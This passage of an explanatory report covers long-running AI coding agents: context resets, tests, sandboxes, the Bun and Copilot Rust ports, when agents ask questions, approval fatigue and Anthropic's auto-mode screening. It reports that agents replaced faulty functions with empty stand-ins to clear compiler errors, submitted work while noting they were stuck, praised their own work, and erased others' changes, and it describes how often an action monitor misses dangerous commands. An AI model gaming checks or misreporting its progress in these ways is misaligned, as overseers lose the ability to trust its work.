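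## How are agents built to work for hours or days on their own?

An agent that works alone for a day can't rely on a person to remind it of the task or point out its mistakes, so its harness has to do both. The best accounts of such harnesses are engineering reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which all sell coding agents and have little reason to publish their failures.

### How a task outlasts the context window

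Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent for a complete returns system that lets customers request a return, print a label and get a refund. The job is too large for one context window. Anthropic published a pattern for such jobs in November 2025, according to the conference site AI Engineer (2026). In the first session, the agent turns the request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. It also creates a progress file, a Git repository and a script that sets up the program.

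The next session reads these files, picks a feature that still fails, and starts work. When its context window fills up, the harness can summarise the older part of the conversation and continue the same session, which developers call compaction. Or it can reset, ending the session and starting a new one that has only the information in the files.

Both methods can lose facts. For example, the agent may learn while building the first feature that the shop doesn't refund delivery charges. If this isn't in the summary or the progress file, the agent may later write code that refunds too much. Repeated compaction can make the problem worse. According to *The codex-rs Architecture* (2026), OpenAI's Codex used to summarise its own earlier summaries, which degraded long sessions until a new version fixed the fault.

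A context reset takes extra time and needs better notes, but Anthropic found it essential for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window, and compaction alone didn't fix this. The problem was largely gone in the next model, Opus 4.5, so Anthropic dropped the resets, an example of how parts of a harness can become unnecessary within months.

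A harness can also keep a complete event log outside the context window, as does the service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. The agent can then look up details that a summary left out, but only if it detects that something is missing.

Agents can also lose track of instructions. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that first put all its guidance into one large file. The file crowded out the task and soon went out of date, so the team replaced it with about 100 lines that point to other documents. AI Engineer's *Harness Engineering*, a summary of a talk by Lopopolo, adds that test results and review comments can bring rules back when they matter. For example, a test that fails whenever the agent changes a payment file would remind it to leave the payment code alone, even after that instruction has dropped out of its context window.

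The basic loop can be very simple. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a short script that starts a new Claude session whenever the last one ends. Each session begins with no memory of the others and reads the notes they left. Sixteen agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions this way in two weeks. *Long-running Agents* suggests that a developer could build something similar in an evening, and that most of the remaining work goes into making it recoverable, secure and easy to monitor.

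### What replaces a person's feedback

An agent working on its own also needs a way to tell good work from bad. The easiest way is to use tests, which run part of the program and compare the result with one that somebody specified in advance, such as a £20 refund for a £20 shirt. Tests can run thousands of times without anyone's attention, but they can't detect a fault that nobody thought to test for.

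Carlini put most of the effort into tests and other feedback for agents that were writing a compiler, which turns code in the language C into a program that a computer can run. Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this. The compiler eventually passed 99% of most test suites, but the programs it produced were less efficient than those from GCC, a widely used compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Tests that check only for correct answers don't measure how long a program takes to produce them.

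Agents can also compare their work with an existing program that does the same job. When Carlini's agents began compiling Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then had GCC, an existing compiler, compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, while the agents' new compiler handled the rest. If Linux worked, the fault wasn't in the files the new compiler had handled. If Linux failed, the agent had GCC compile more of those files and tried again, which gradually narrowed down the fault. This let each agent look for a different bug.

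A reference program can supply the right answer even for cases that have no test. It does not help where the new program should behave differently, and agents that copy it may also copy its mistakes.

A second agent can review qualities that are harder to define, such as whether a page is easy to use. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work, and that it is easier to make a separate reviewer sceptical than to make the builder self-critical. Even so, early reviewers found real faults, dismissed them and approved the work. Their judgements seemed reasonable only after several rounds of changes to their instructions.

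Anthropic's reviewer opened each program in a browser and clicked through it. In a music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. But it couldn't hear, so it was little use for judging the music. On another project, it missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. A reviewer works from the same written brief as the builder, so if the brief omits a requirement such as tax, both may miss it.

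Review can be expensive. When Anthropic asked for a program for making simple video games, a planner, builder and reviewer together cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. The game from the larger system was playable, although a wall blocked the player's way. Some of the extra money paid for a more ambitious product, because the planner had expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features. With the later Opus 4.6, Anthropic found the reviewer unnecessary for tasks that the model could do reliably alone.

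Agents may also stop when a task is only partly done, so a long run needs explicit completion criteria. Before each stage of the game project, the builder and reviewer agreed on what they would test, and the level editor stage had 27 criteria. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes an experiment at Cursor with hundreds of agents, in which a separate judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Completion criteria can reveal that a feature is missing only if they include that feature, and an agent may satisfy them without doing what the person wanted.

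### Saved versions and restricted environments

Some mistakes will get past every check, so the harness also needs a way to undo them. Coding agents usually save their work in Git after each small step. If the tenth change to the returns system breaks refunds, the agent or the developer can go back to the ninth. Frequent saves also let a reviewer who finds a mistake late keep the work done before it.

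Restoring a saved version can't unsend an email or recover files the agent never saved, so many harnesses also run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment with its own files and limited access to everything else. Carlini's agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, so Carlini could switch off permission requests. One agent accidentally shut down its own loop, which is a nuisance in a sandbox but could be serious on a company's main server.

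A sandbox protects less once the agent needs to reach systems outside it, for example to look up an order. Anyone who tricks the agent might then steal the passwords it uses. Anthropic's service keeps passwords and access keys outside the sandbox, and a separate program adds them when the agent calls a tool. The agent never sees these credentials, but it can still use the tool to do the wrong thing.

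### Surviving crashes and long waits

Some tasks take weeks because the agent has to wait for other people. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. The agent works only in short bursts, but its computer may restart at any point in those weeks.

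Durable execution lets the task survive a crash. The system records the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again from the start but uses the recorded results instead of repeating completed steps, so it doesn't request new quotes or bother the manager again.

The computer can still crash after the agent acts but before the action is recorded. If this happens just after the supplier accepts an order, the agent will find no record of it and may place a second one. A common solution is to give each order a unique number, so that the supplier's system can recognise and ignore the duplicate.

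Changes in the world while the agent waits are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent gets a quote of £2 a part on Monday and the manager approves it on Wednesday, but by then the supplier has raised the price to £2.40. The record restores Monday's quote, which is now wrong. The agent should check the price again just before ordering and go back to the manager if it has changed. It should also check that nobody else has ordered the parts in the meantime.

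Coding agents have the same problem on long runs. While an agent works on its own copy of a program for 30 hours, other people may change the same files, and tests that passed on the copy may fail once the changes are merged. Carlini's agents fetched each other's changes before submitting their own. They often found conflicts but could usually resolve them.

### How Bun moved to Rust in 11 days

Anthropic's Claude Code depends on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing this had caused crashes and memory leaks. The language Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that rewriting Bun's 535,000 lines of code by hand would have taken three engineers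 about a year, time the team would never have spent.

In May 2026, Sumner tried it with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, and Sumner works there. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust code often has to specify, and recorded this in a second document. Sumner read both documents.

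The agents began with three files before attempting all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. Within about two minutes of starting the full job, the agents were interfering with each other because they shared one working copy, and some used Git commands that set aside or erased changes the others hadn't yet saved. Sumner banned those commands and split the work among four copies, with 16 agents on each.

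At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, while a person can read about 40, assuming six words a line and the reading speed given earlier. Sumner therefore read samples, checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real faults, and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong instead of fixing the code by hand.

None of the code worked at first. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which became the agents' list of tasks. Some agents cleared errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped within a few hours.

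The agents then worked on getting Bun's existing tests to pass. These were written in TypeScript, so they didn't depend on whether Bun itself used Zig or Rust. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the start, every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, and Sumner merged the new code into the main project. The tests made over a million checks on each system, and the agents had not skipped or deleted any of them.

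The AI work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. The three-hour briefing was only a small part of the human effort, because Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. If he worked 12 hours a day, he spent 132 hours, while three engineers working by hand for a year would spend about 5,400, or about 41 times as many. Both figures are guesses, and the 132 hours exclude the later repairs and the 11 rounds of security review.

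Sumner reports 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and then broke. The team has fixed them all. In one case, an agent had left a temporary number in the code, which reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but presumably none of the tests did. Another fault appeared only in the version for users, not in the debugging version.

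The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that Claude Code contained the Rust version, so it was already widely used, although Bun had not yet made it a standard release.

### How GitHub replaced its Copilot software piece by piece

GitHub moved more slowly when it rewrote the Copilot runtime, the harness behind its Copilot agent. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, coding agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of Rust that replaced the TypeScript code. The work took about 14.5 weeks and roughly $120,000 in AI costs. GitHub credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Stephen Toub led the work but colleagues reviewed the new code and connected it to other software.

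Sumner had replaced everything at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub accepted that extra work and moved its Copilot runtime to Rust through 128 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before they are added to the main program). InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that old and new code could call each other throughout, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions.

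Both approaches avoid a common problem with rewrites, where developers keep adding features to the old program and the new one has to catch up. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how this can stretch a nine-month plan to more than two years. Bun's port was finished before the old program could change much, while GitHub's team could add features as it gradually replaced the old code.

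The gradual approach also spread out the review. Counting only the final code, the average pull request contained at least 6,000 lines, which would take about two and a half hours to read at 40 lines a minute. The whole program would take 333 hours. Several reviewers could have read it all in 14.5 weeks, but careful review is much slower than reading, and Jovanović reports that no human read all of the code.

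The new runtime was three to six times faster in GitHub's benchmarks when it ran as a separate process. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) argues that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. He estimates that it would have taken a whole team a year or two (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

### How much of the intent already existed?

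Both ports started from an existing program that determined most of the details a brief leaves open. Sumner mainly had to explain what should change, which took three hours. The agents could read the old code or run the tests to find out, for example, what Bun should do with an unusual file. The table compares the ports with projects that had less to copy.

| Project | Time taken | Lines of code | AI cost | People | What already defined the result |
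|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | 11 days | About 780,000 | $165,000 | One engineer | The old program and its tests |
| Copilot runtime | 14.5 weeks | Over 800,000 | $120,000 | One main engineer, with colleagues | The old program |
| C compiler | 2 weeks | 100,000 | Just under $20,000 | One researcher | Test suites and GCC |
| OpenAI's internal product | 5 months | About 1 million | Not published | Three engineers, later seven | No existing program |
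| Anthropic's music program | 4 hours | Not published | $124 | One person | A one-sentence request |

The AI cost of the first three projects was similar, at 15 to 21 cents a line, but the human effort varied much more. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI started with an empty repository and had agents write every line. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, sometimes while the engineers slept. But people still had to choose what to build, turn users' comments into criteria, and check the results. For a while they also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, until they had written enough rules for agents to do most of the cleanup.

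The OpenAI team spent at least 15 engineer-months (five months with at least three engineers), compared with 11 days for Sumner. Starting from an existing program can't explain all of this difference, because the OpenAI team began with much older models and also had to build its harness. Lopopolo still estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The comparison suggests that agents can help a great deal without an existing program, but people then have to stay involved for longer.

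One sentence was enough to request the music program because it was only a demonstration. The planner made up most of the details, and almost any reasonable music program would have done. A business that wanted a particular product would have had to correct many of the planner's guesses.

Many of the longest runs in Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* also had something to copy. A 30-hour run built a mobile app from an existing web app, and a 25-hour run reorganised a system for logins and permissions. But a 36-hour run built a new chat platform, so long runs don't require an existing version. When Cursor's own staff had an agent write new network controls, testing found few faults, and most of the follow-up work was on things the staff hadn't specified in the request.

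Agents can't copy all of a program's intent from its code, even when the program is complete. Most of Bun's regressions came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. For instance, the Zig version ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files, while the Rust version crashed. Nobody may have decided that Bun should ignore that byte, but users could still depend on that behavior.

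The programs and tests also took years of human work. Sumner's three-hour briefing was enough because he and others had already specified Bun in great detail for other reasons. If the shop wanted to move an existing returns system to a new language, its developer could benefit from earlier work in the same way. For a new system, someone would still have to decide whether customers get their delivery charges back, because an agent couldn't work that out by writing tests.

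## When should an agent stop for an answer or an approval?

An agent building the shop's returns system can't tell from the code whether customers should get their delivery charges back. It can guess or stop and ask. Frequent questions bring back the interruptions that long runs are meant to avoid, but a wrong guess can waste hours of work.

### Comparing the cost of a question with the cost of a guess

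*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes the choice of whether to stop and ask as a comparison of expected benefits and drawbacks. Its example is LookOut, a program that read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut opened the calendar, asked first, or did nothing.

Suppose a wrong guess about delivery charges would cost 40 minutes of rework, and a question would take 4 minutes of the developer's time. If the guess is wrong with probability $p$, guessing costs $40p$ minutes on average, so asking pays when

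$$40p > 4, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 10\%$$

An agent should stop and ask when its chance of guessing wrong is higher than the loss from asking divided by the loss from a wrong guess, so the threshold changes with the situation. The numbers here are invented.

| Situation | Cost of asking (minutes) | Cost of a wrong guess (minutes) | Ask if the chance of a wrong guess is above |
|---|---|---|---|
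| The developer is free to answer | 4 | 40 | 10% |
| The developer needs 10 more minutes to get back into other work | 14 | 40 | 35% |
| The developer is away for two hours, and each idle agent-hour costs as much as 6 minutes of the developer's time | 16 | 40 | 40% |
| The developer can reverse a wrong guess in 8 minutes | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| A wrong guess would send incorrect refunds to hundreds of customers | 4 | 4,000 | 0.1% |

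If the agent can work on something else while it waits, it loses no time, and the threshold for an absent developer falls back to 10%. The agent can also make a guess easier to reverse, for example by putting the rule about delivery charges in one clearly marked place.

The calculation assumes that an answer always prevents the mistake. If the developer knows the answer only half the time, the threshold doubles to 20%. A question is also useless if no answer would change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) includes such cases in its benchmark tasks by hiding some facts that would tell the agent more about the situation but wouldn't change the best decision.

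When an agent can also do nothing, as LookOut could, it needs two thresholds to decide whether to act, ask or do nothing. Suppose the agent suspects that the shop's gift-card page needs a returns button too, though nobody asked for one. An unwanted button takes 20 minutes to review and remove, a missing one takes 10 minutes to request later, and a question takes 2 minutes. The agent should leave the button out if the chance that the developer wants it is below 20%, add it if the chance is above 90%, and ask if the chance is in between.

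The hard part is estimating these chances. LookOut made the same kind of decision repeatedly, and Horvitz could train it on about 1,000 emails already labelled as relevant or irrelevant to scheduling, but a coding agent meets new kinds of gaps in every task.

### What an interruption costs

Answering an agent's question may take a minute, but getting back to other work can take much longer. A 2007 study by Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz logged how 27 Microsoft employees used their computers over two weeks. When an email or message alert drew people away, they spent nearly 10 minutes on whatever it led to, then took another 10 to 15 minutes to return to focused work on the original task. They spent part of those 10 to 15 minutes in other programs, so the delay overstates how long they needed to remember what they were doing. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber later analysed 10,000 programming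 sessions and found that programmers began editing code within a minute of returning in only about one session in ten.

The main harm from interruptions may be strain rather than lost time. In a 2008 experiment, Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke interrupted people who were answering emails. These people finished faster than those left alone, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and effort. Counting only time, as above, leaves out these effects.

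The timing of an interruption also matters. Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey found in 2004 that people were less annoyed by interruptions at natural breaks in a task than by badly timed ones. Similarly, LookOut recorded how long people read messages of different lengths before turning to the calendar, and delayed its offers to match. An agent could hold its questions until the developer finishes whatever else they are doing. All of these studies predate today's agents, though, and a question about a task the developer has just briefed may be less disruptive than an unrelated email.

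### Do agents notice what they are missing?

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested in *Ambig-SWE* whether agents can recover missing information by asking for it. They took 500 real software bugs and had a language model shorten the descriptions, leaving out details such as error messages. The agents had to question a simulated user who had the full description. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many bugs this way as it did when given the full descriptions. For Llama 3.1, an older open model, the figure was 54%.

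The agents did much worse when they had to decide whether to ask. When told neutrally that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the shortened descriptions and asked needlessly for 8% of the complete ones. When it was told that asking was critical to success, those figures fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the instructions encouraged it.

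*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in newer models. People added three to five gaps to each of 300 tasks. One task, for example, was to count the "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database, with no definition of "quick". The table combines these results with those of Pu and colleagues, described earlier. Each figure is the share of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

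| Study and task | Model | Full information | Information missing, no questions | Information missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, tasks using outside tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Pu and colleagues, software repair | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Trinh and colleagues, database queries | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | Near zero | 39.3% |
| Trinh and colleagues, database queries | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | Near zero | 17.3% |
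| Trinh and colleagues, software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | Near zero | 9.4% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | Near zero | 1.3% |

The near-zero results are by design, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever solve without asking. An agent also had to find every gap to pass, so the scores make the agents' questions look worse than they were. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions covering 61% of the gaps. If it had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. It would then succeed in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score. In ordinary work, an agent that finds three of four gaps still saves the person some corrections.

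These results suggest that agents have more trouble noticing a gap than using the answer. Agents that notice a problem also don't always stop. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway.

Models can be trained to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On those numbers alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The model also received a reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. After training, it was better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software.

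Agents also ask fewer questions when told that the person is busy. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they told it that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124. The improvement from asking fell by only about a third, from 25.6 points to 16.7, so the questions it dropped were less useful on average than those it kept.

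### When does an answer come too late?

Most gaps in a task become apparent only once the agent has looked around, so it can't ask everything before it starts and then let the person leave. In a test by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in a database task when it had access to the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly answers lose their value during a run. The researchers gave agents 84 tasks with information missing and supplied it at different points, whether or not the agent had asked. On tasks using outside tools, agents succeeded 40% of the time if they never learned the goal, 78% if they learned it a tenth of the way through, and 50% if they learned it three tenths of the way through. Missing inputs, such as which file to use, lost value more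 slowly.

Information about the goal can still help late in a run. In Gulati and colleagues' software repair tasks, learning the goal nine tenths of the way through raised success from 46% to 71%, perhaps because the agent could still change the code. They conclude that this information loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a run, which is too strong as a general rule. Their tool tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so a tenth of the way through means the first or second action. Each of these comparisons also included only about 20 combinations of task and model.

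Agents left to themselves often asked late or not at all. Each model was given 100 sessions of simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of them, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A sensible compromise is a short exploratory run that ends with the agent's questions, followed by a long run that uses the answers. Similarly, in tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking. It solved nearly as many faults as Qwen 3 Coder and asked about four questions per task, compared with Qwen's six.

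In most of these experiments, a language model played the user and answered immediately. The experiments therefore measure how much answers help the agent but not how much answering burdens a person, and the decision to ask depends on both.

### Five kinds of checkpoint

An agent may also have to stop because someone has decided in advance that a person must review the work.

| Checkpoint | What the person sees | What it can catch | What it costs |
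|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | One command or edit, before it happens | Harmful actions, including those that leave no trace in the result | Up to hundreds of interruptions a day |
| The plan | The intended steps, before work begins | A misunderstood goal or a poor approach | One careful review, with nothing to test yet |
| Milestones | Partial results | Mistakes, before more work depends on them | A few interruptions, and possibly idle agents |
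| Exceptions | Only the cases that the agent or a monitor refers to a person | Problems that the agent or monitor recognises | Few interruptions, but unrecognised problems get through |
| The final result | The finished work | Faults that are visible in the result | One long review, and rework if the mistake was early |

Approving each action lets a person catch harm that the other checkpoints can miss because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an action's effects may never appear in the finished code. If the agent uploads customer records to an outside service while testing, a reviewer who reads only the final change won't know. But the person has to understand the request, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that prompts usually show a command and not what it will do to the person's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in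 the script to run.

A plan is easier to judge than a permission request, and people seem to take it more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, though this may be because more of the plans deserve rejection. However, *Waypoint* cites evidence that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust, and that some people review the code less carefully because they assume the agent followed the plan. A list of steps also doesn't show which steps are based on guesses.

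The best direct evidence for milestones comes from *When Should Users Check?* (2025), an experiment with 48 people. Confirming the agent's work at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. An earlier, smaller exploratory study had found dissatisfaction with checking only at the end.

Letting an agent stop only for exceptions works only if it hands problems to a person when it should. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents repair tasks and then created obstacles, some of which only a person could remove, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. In those cases, agents had enough evidence of the obstacle in 98.6% of runs, usually within about ten steps, yet 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person reduced that share to 6.7%. Adding the tool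 also made it clear that agents could leave the task unfinished, which may explain part of the reduction. One model rarely used the tool, and agents sometimes handed over problems that would have cleared if they had tried again.

People who review only the final result miss decisions that the agent never mentions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether automatic monitors can find these decisions in the records of long runs, including assumptions the agent made because the requirements were incomplete. If the returns agent assumes that nobody returns gift cards, the finished system may look complete even though it can't handle those returns. A short list of these assumptions would help the developer more than another hour of reading code.

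### Why people approve almost everything

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Most requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of carelessness. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

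The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting a company's database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to reduce approval requests by default. Still, the decline during the session is hard to explain without fatigue. Fatigue isn't the only problem, though, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

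Time pressure can also lead people to approve requests carelessly. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved them without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". By Anthropic's count, 62% of people who use Claude Code from the command line had either switched off permission checks at some point or told it not to ask again about commands.

Approving every request by hand can be a poor use of a developer's attention. If each request takes five seconds to approve, 1,000 requests take 83 minutes. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the developer catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Catching one dangerous request then takes roughly ten hours of approvals.

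People may also become less careful in larger reviews as they do more of them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared people's early and late reviews of code changes by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. The changes hadn't become smaller, and the approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same period. Better agents could explain some of the rise, but the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the date of the review.

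### Letting software screen routine actions

In response, some companies now use software to screen agents' actions and involve a person only when necessary. Anthropic released a trial version of such a system, called auto mode, in March 2026, and in August made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

Auto mode allows edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo later, and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. A separate model checks all other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

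In Anthropic's tests before the March release, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous actions that agents had really attempted. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the system had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to tidy up a code change does not give permission to overwrite its history.

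Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the August experiment, while the testers blocked 13.6%. These commands were probably easier to judge than the 52 real cases, because they were chosen to be clearly dangerous. So far, the evidence comparing people with automatic screening comes mainly from Anthropic's own tests.

Screening removes many requests for permission, but it doesn't resolve questions about what the person wants. Auto mode might stop an agent from deleting the shop's order history, but it probably wouldn't stop one from leaving delivery charges out of a refund.

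### Which actions still need a person?

The calculation at the start of this section supports human approval when a mistake would cause a large loss or be impossible to undo. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a batch of refunds is wrong, the mistake would lose 4,000 minutes, and screening catches 83% of such mistakes. The expected loss after screening is 0.01 × 0.17 × 4,000 = 6.8 minutes, so a 4-minute approval is worthwhile if the person always catches the mistake. If the person catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the 4-minute approval saves less than a minute.

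Human approval has to work much better than it did in Anthropic's experiment to be worth requiring. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

It's a reasonable guess that people would catch far more mistakes if agents asked rarely and explained each request clearly, but none of these studies tested this. The shop owner learns very little from "Run this script?" but can check "Refund £18,400 to 412 customers, including delivery charges?"

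*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the checkpoint to the possible harm. For low-risk steps, keeping a record and checking it afterwards is enough. Payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders generally need a preview or explicit approval. The paper also suggests making actions reversible where possible, for example by saving an email as a draft. The person can then review several drafts together instead of being interrupted for each one.

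Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an agent should get more freedom only where there is evidence that the system can detect failures, recover safely and keep a person in control. By this standard, an agent could edit the returns code alone much sooner than it could send refunds alone. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that customers depend on).

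A person can also know something that no screening system does. The shop's agent was following the owner's written policy when it tried to close the school's account, so a check for unauthorised actions would probably have let it continue. A request for approval that named the school and showed that the school paid once a term might have reminded the owner of the agreement they had made by phone.

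## How can each handoff carry more of what the other side needs?

A handoff is any point where work passes between a person and an agent, or between two agents or sessions. Approval requests are one kind, and other kinds can also carry more of what the reader needs. Suppose the developer hands the shop's returns system to an agent on Monday. The agent's session breaks off on Tuesday, a new session takes over, and the finished work comes back on Wednesday. These handoffs call for a brief for the agent, a progress note for the new session, and a report for the developer.

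### The brief

| Field | What the developer writes | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Customers can request a return, print a label and get a refund | The agent builds only part of the system, or something else |
| Reasons | Staff spend two hours a day handling returns by email | The agent meets the goal but misses its purpose, for example with a form that staff still have to copy by hand |
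| Limits | Don't refund delivery charges or change the payment code | The agent breaks a rule that the developer took for granted |
| Acceptance tests | A £20 shirt with £4 delivery gives a £20 refund | The agent stops too early because "finished" was never defined |
| Authority | Edit and test a copy of the code, but don't send refunds or email customers | The agent does something nobody approved, or keeps asking for permission it doesn't need |

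The reasons are easy to leave out because the agent can start without them, but they help with cases the brief doesn't cover, and no brief covers everything. If a customer returns three items at once, an agent that knows about the two hours of email will probably put them on one label.

In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied briefs that one agent writes for others. Their main agent splits a research question into parts and gives each part to a subagent, which sees only its brief. When the brief contained only an instruction, subagents tended to search aimlessly or check facts that the main agent had already confirmed. The researchers therefore required every brief to explain why the subtask mattered, what was known, what was uncertain, and which approaches had already failed.

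On 200 hard search questions, the model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 without subagents, 50.0 when it could call subagents but had no guidance on using them, and 57.7 with the full design. The first gain amounts to fewer than five questions and could easily be luck. The second is more convincing, but the full design also encouraged the model to delegate more and required subagents to cite sources, so it's unclear how much the fuller briefs contributed.

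A brief with five fields also takes time to write, and it isn't worth the trouble for a change that takes five minutes by hand. Tomašev and colleagues likewise would skip their much heavier delegation procedures for short, routine tasks with little at stake.

### Notes for whoever takes over

When Tuesday's session breaks off, the new session has the same files. They show that the refund calculation has changed, but not why or whether the change passed its tests. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured how much extra work this causes.

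The researchers took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests, that would each take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. An agent using the small open model Qwen began each task. The researchers interrupted it at up to three points: after its first edit to the code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This gave 181 half-finished tasks. They froze the files for each one and had a new agent continue from there, once with each of four kinds of information about the earlier work. They did this with three successor models, for a total of 2,172 runs.

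The table gives the median number of events (actions by the agent and results from its tools) and the share of tasks solved.

| Received besides the task and the files | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| The full log of earlier work | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| A free-form summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
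| A structured note | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

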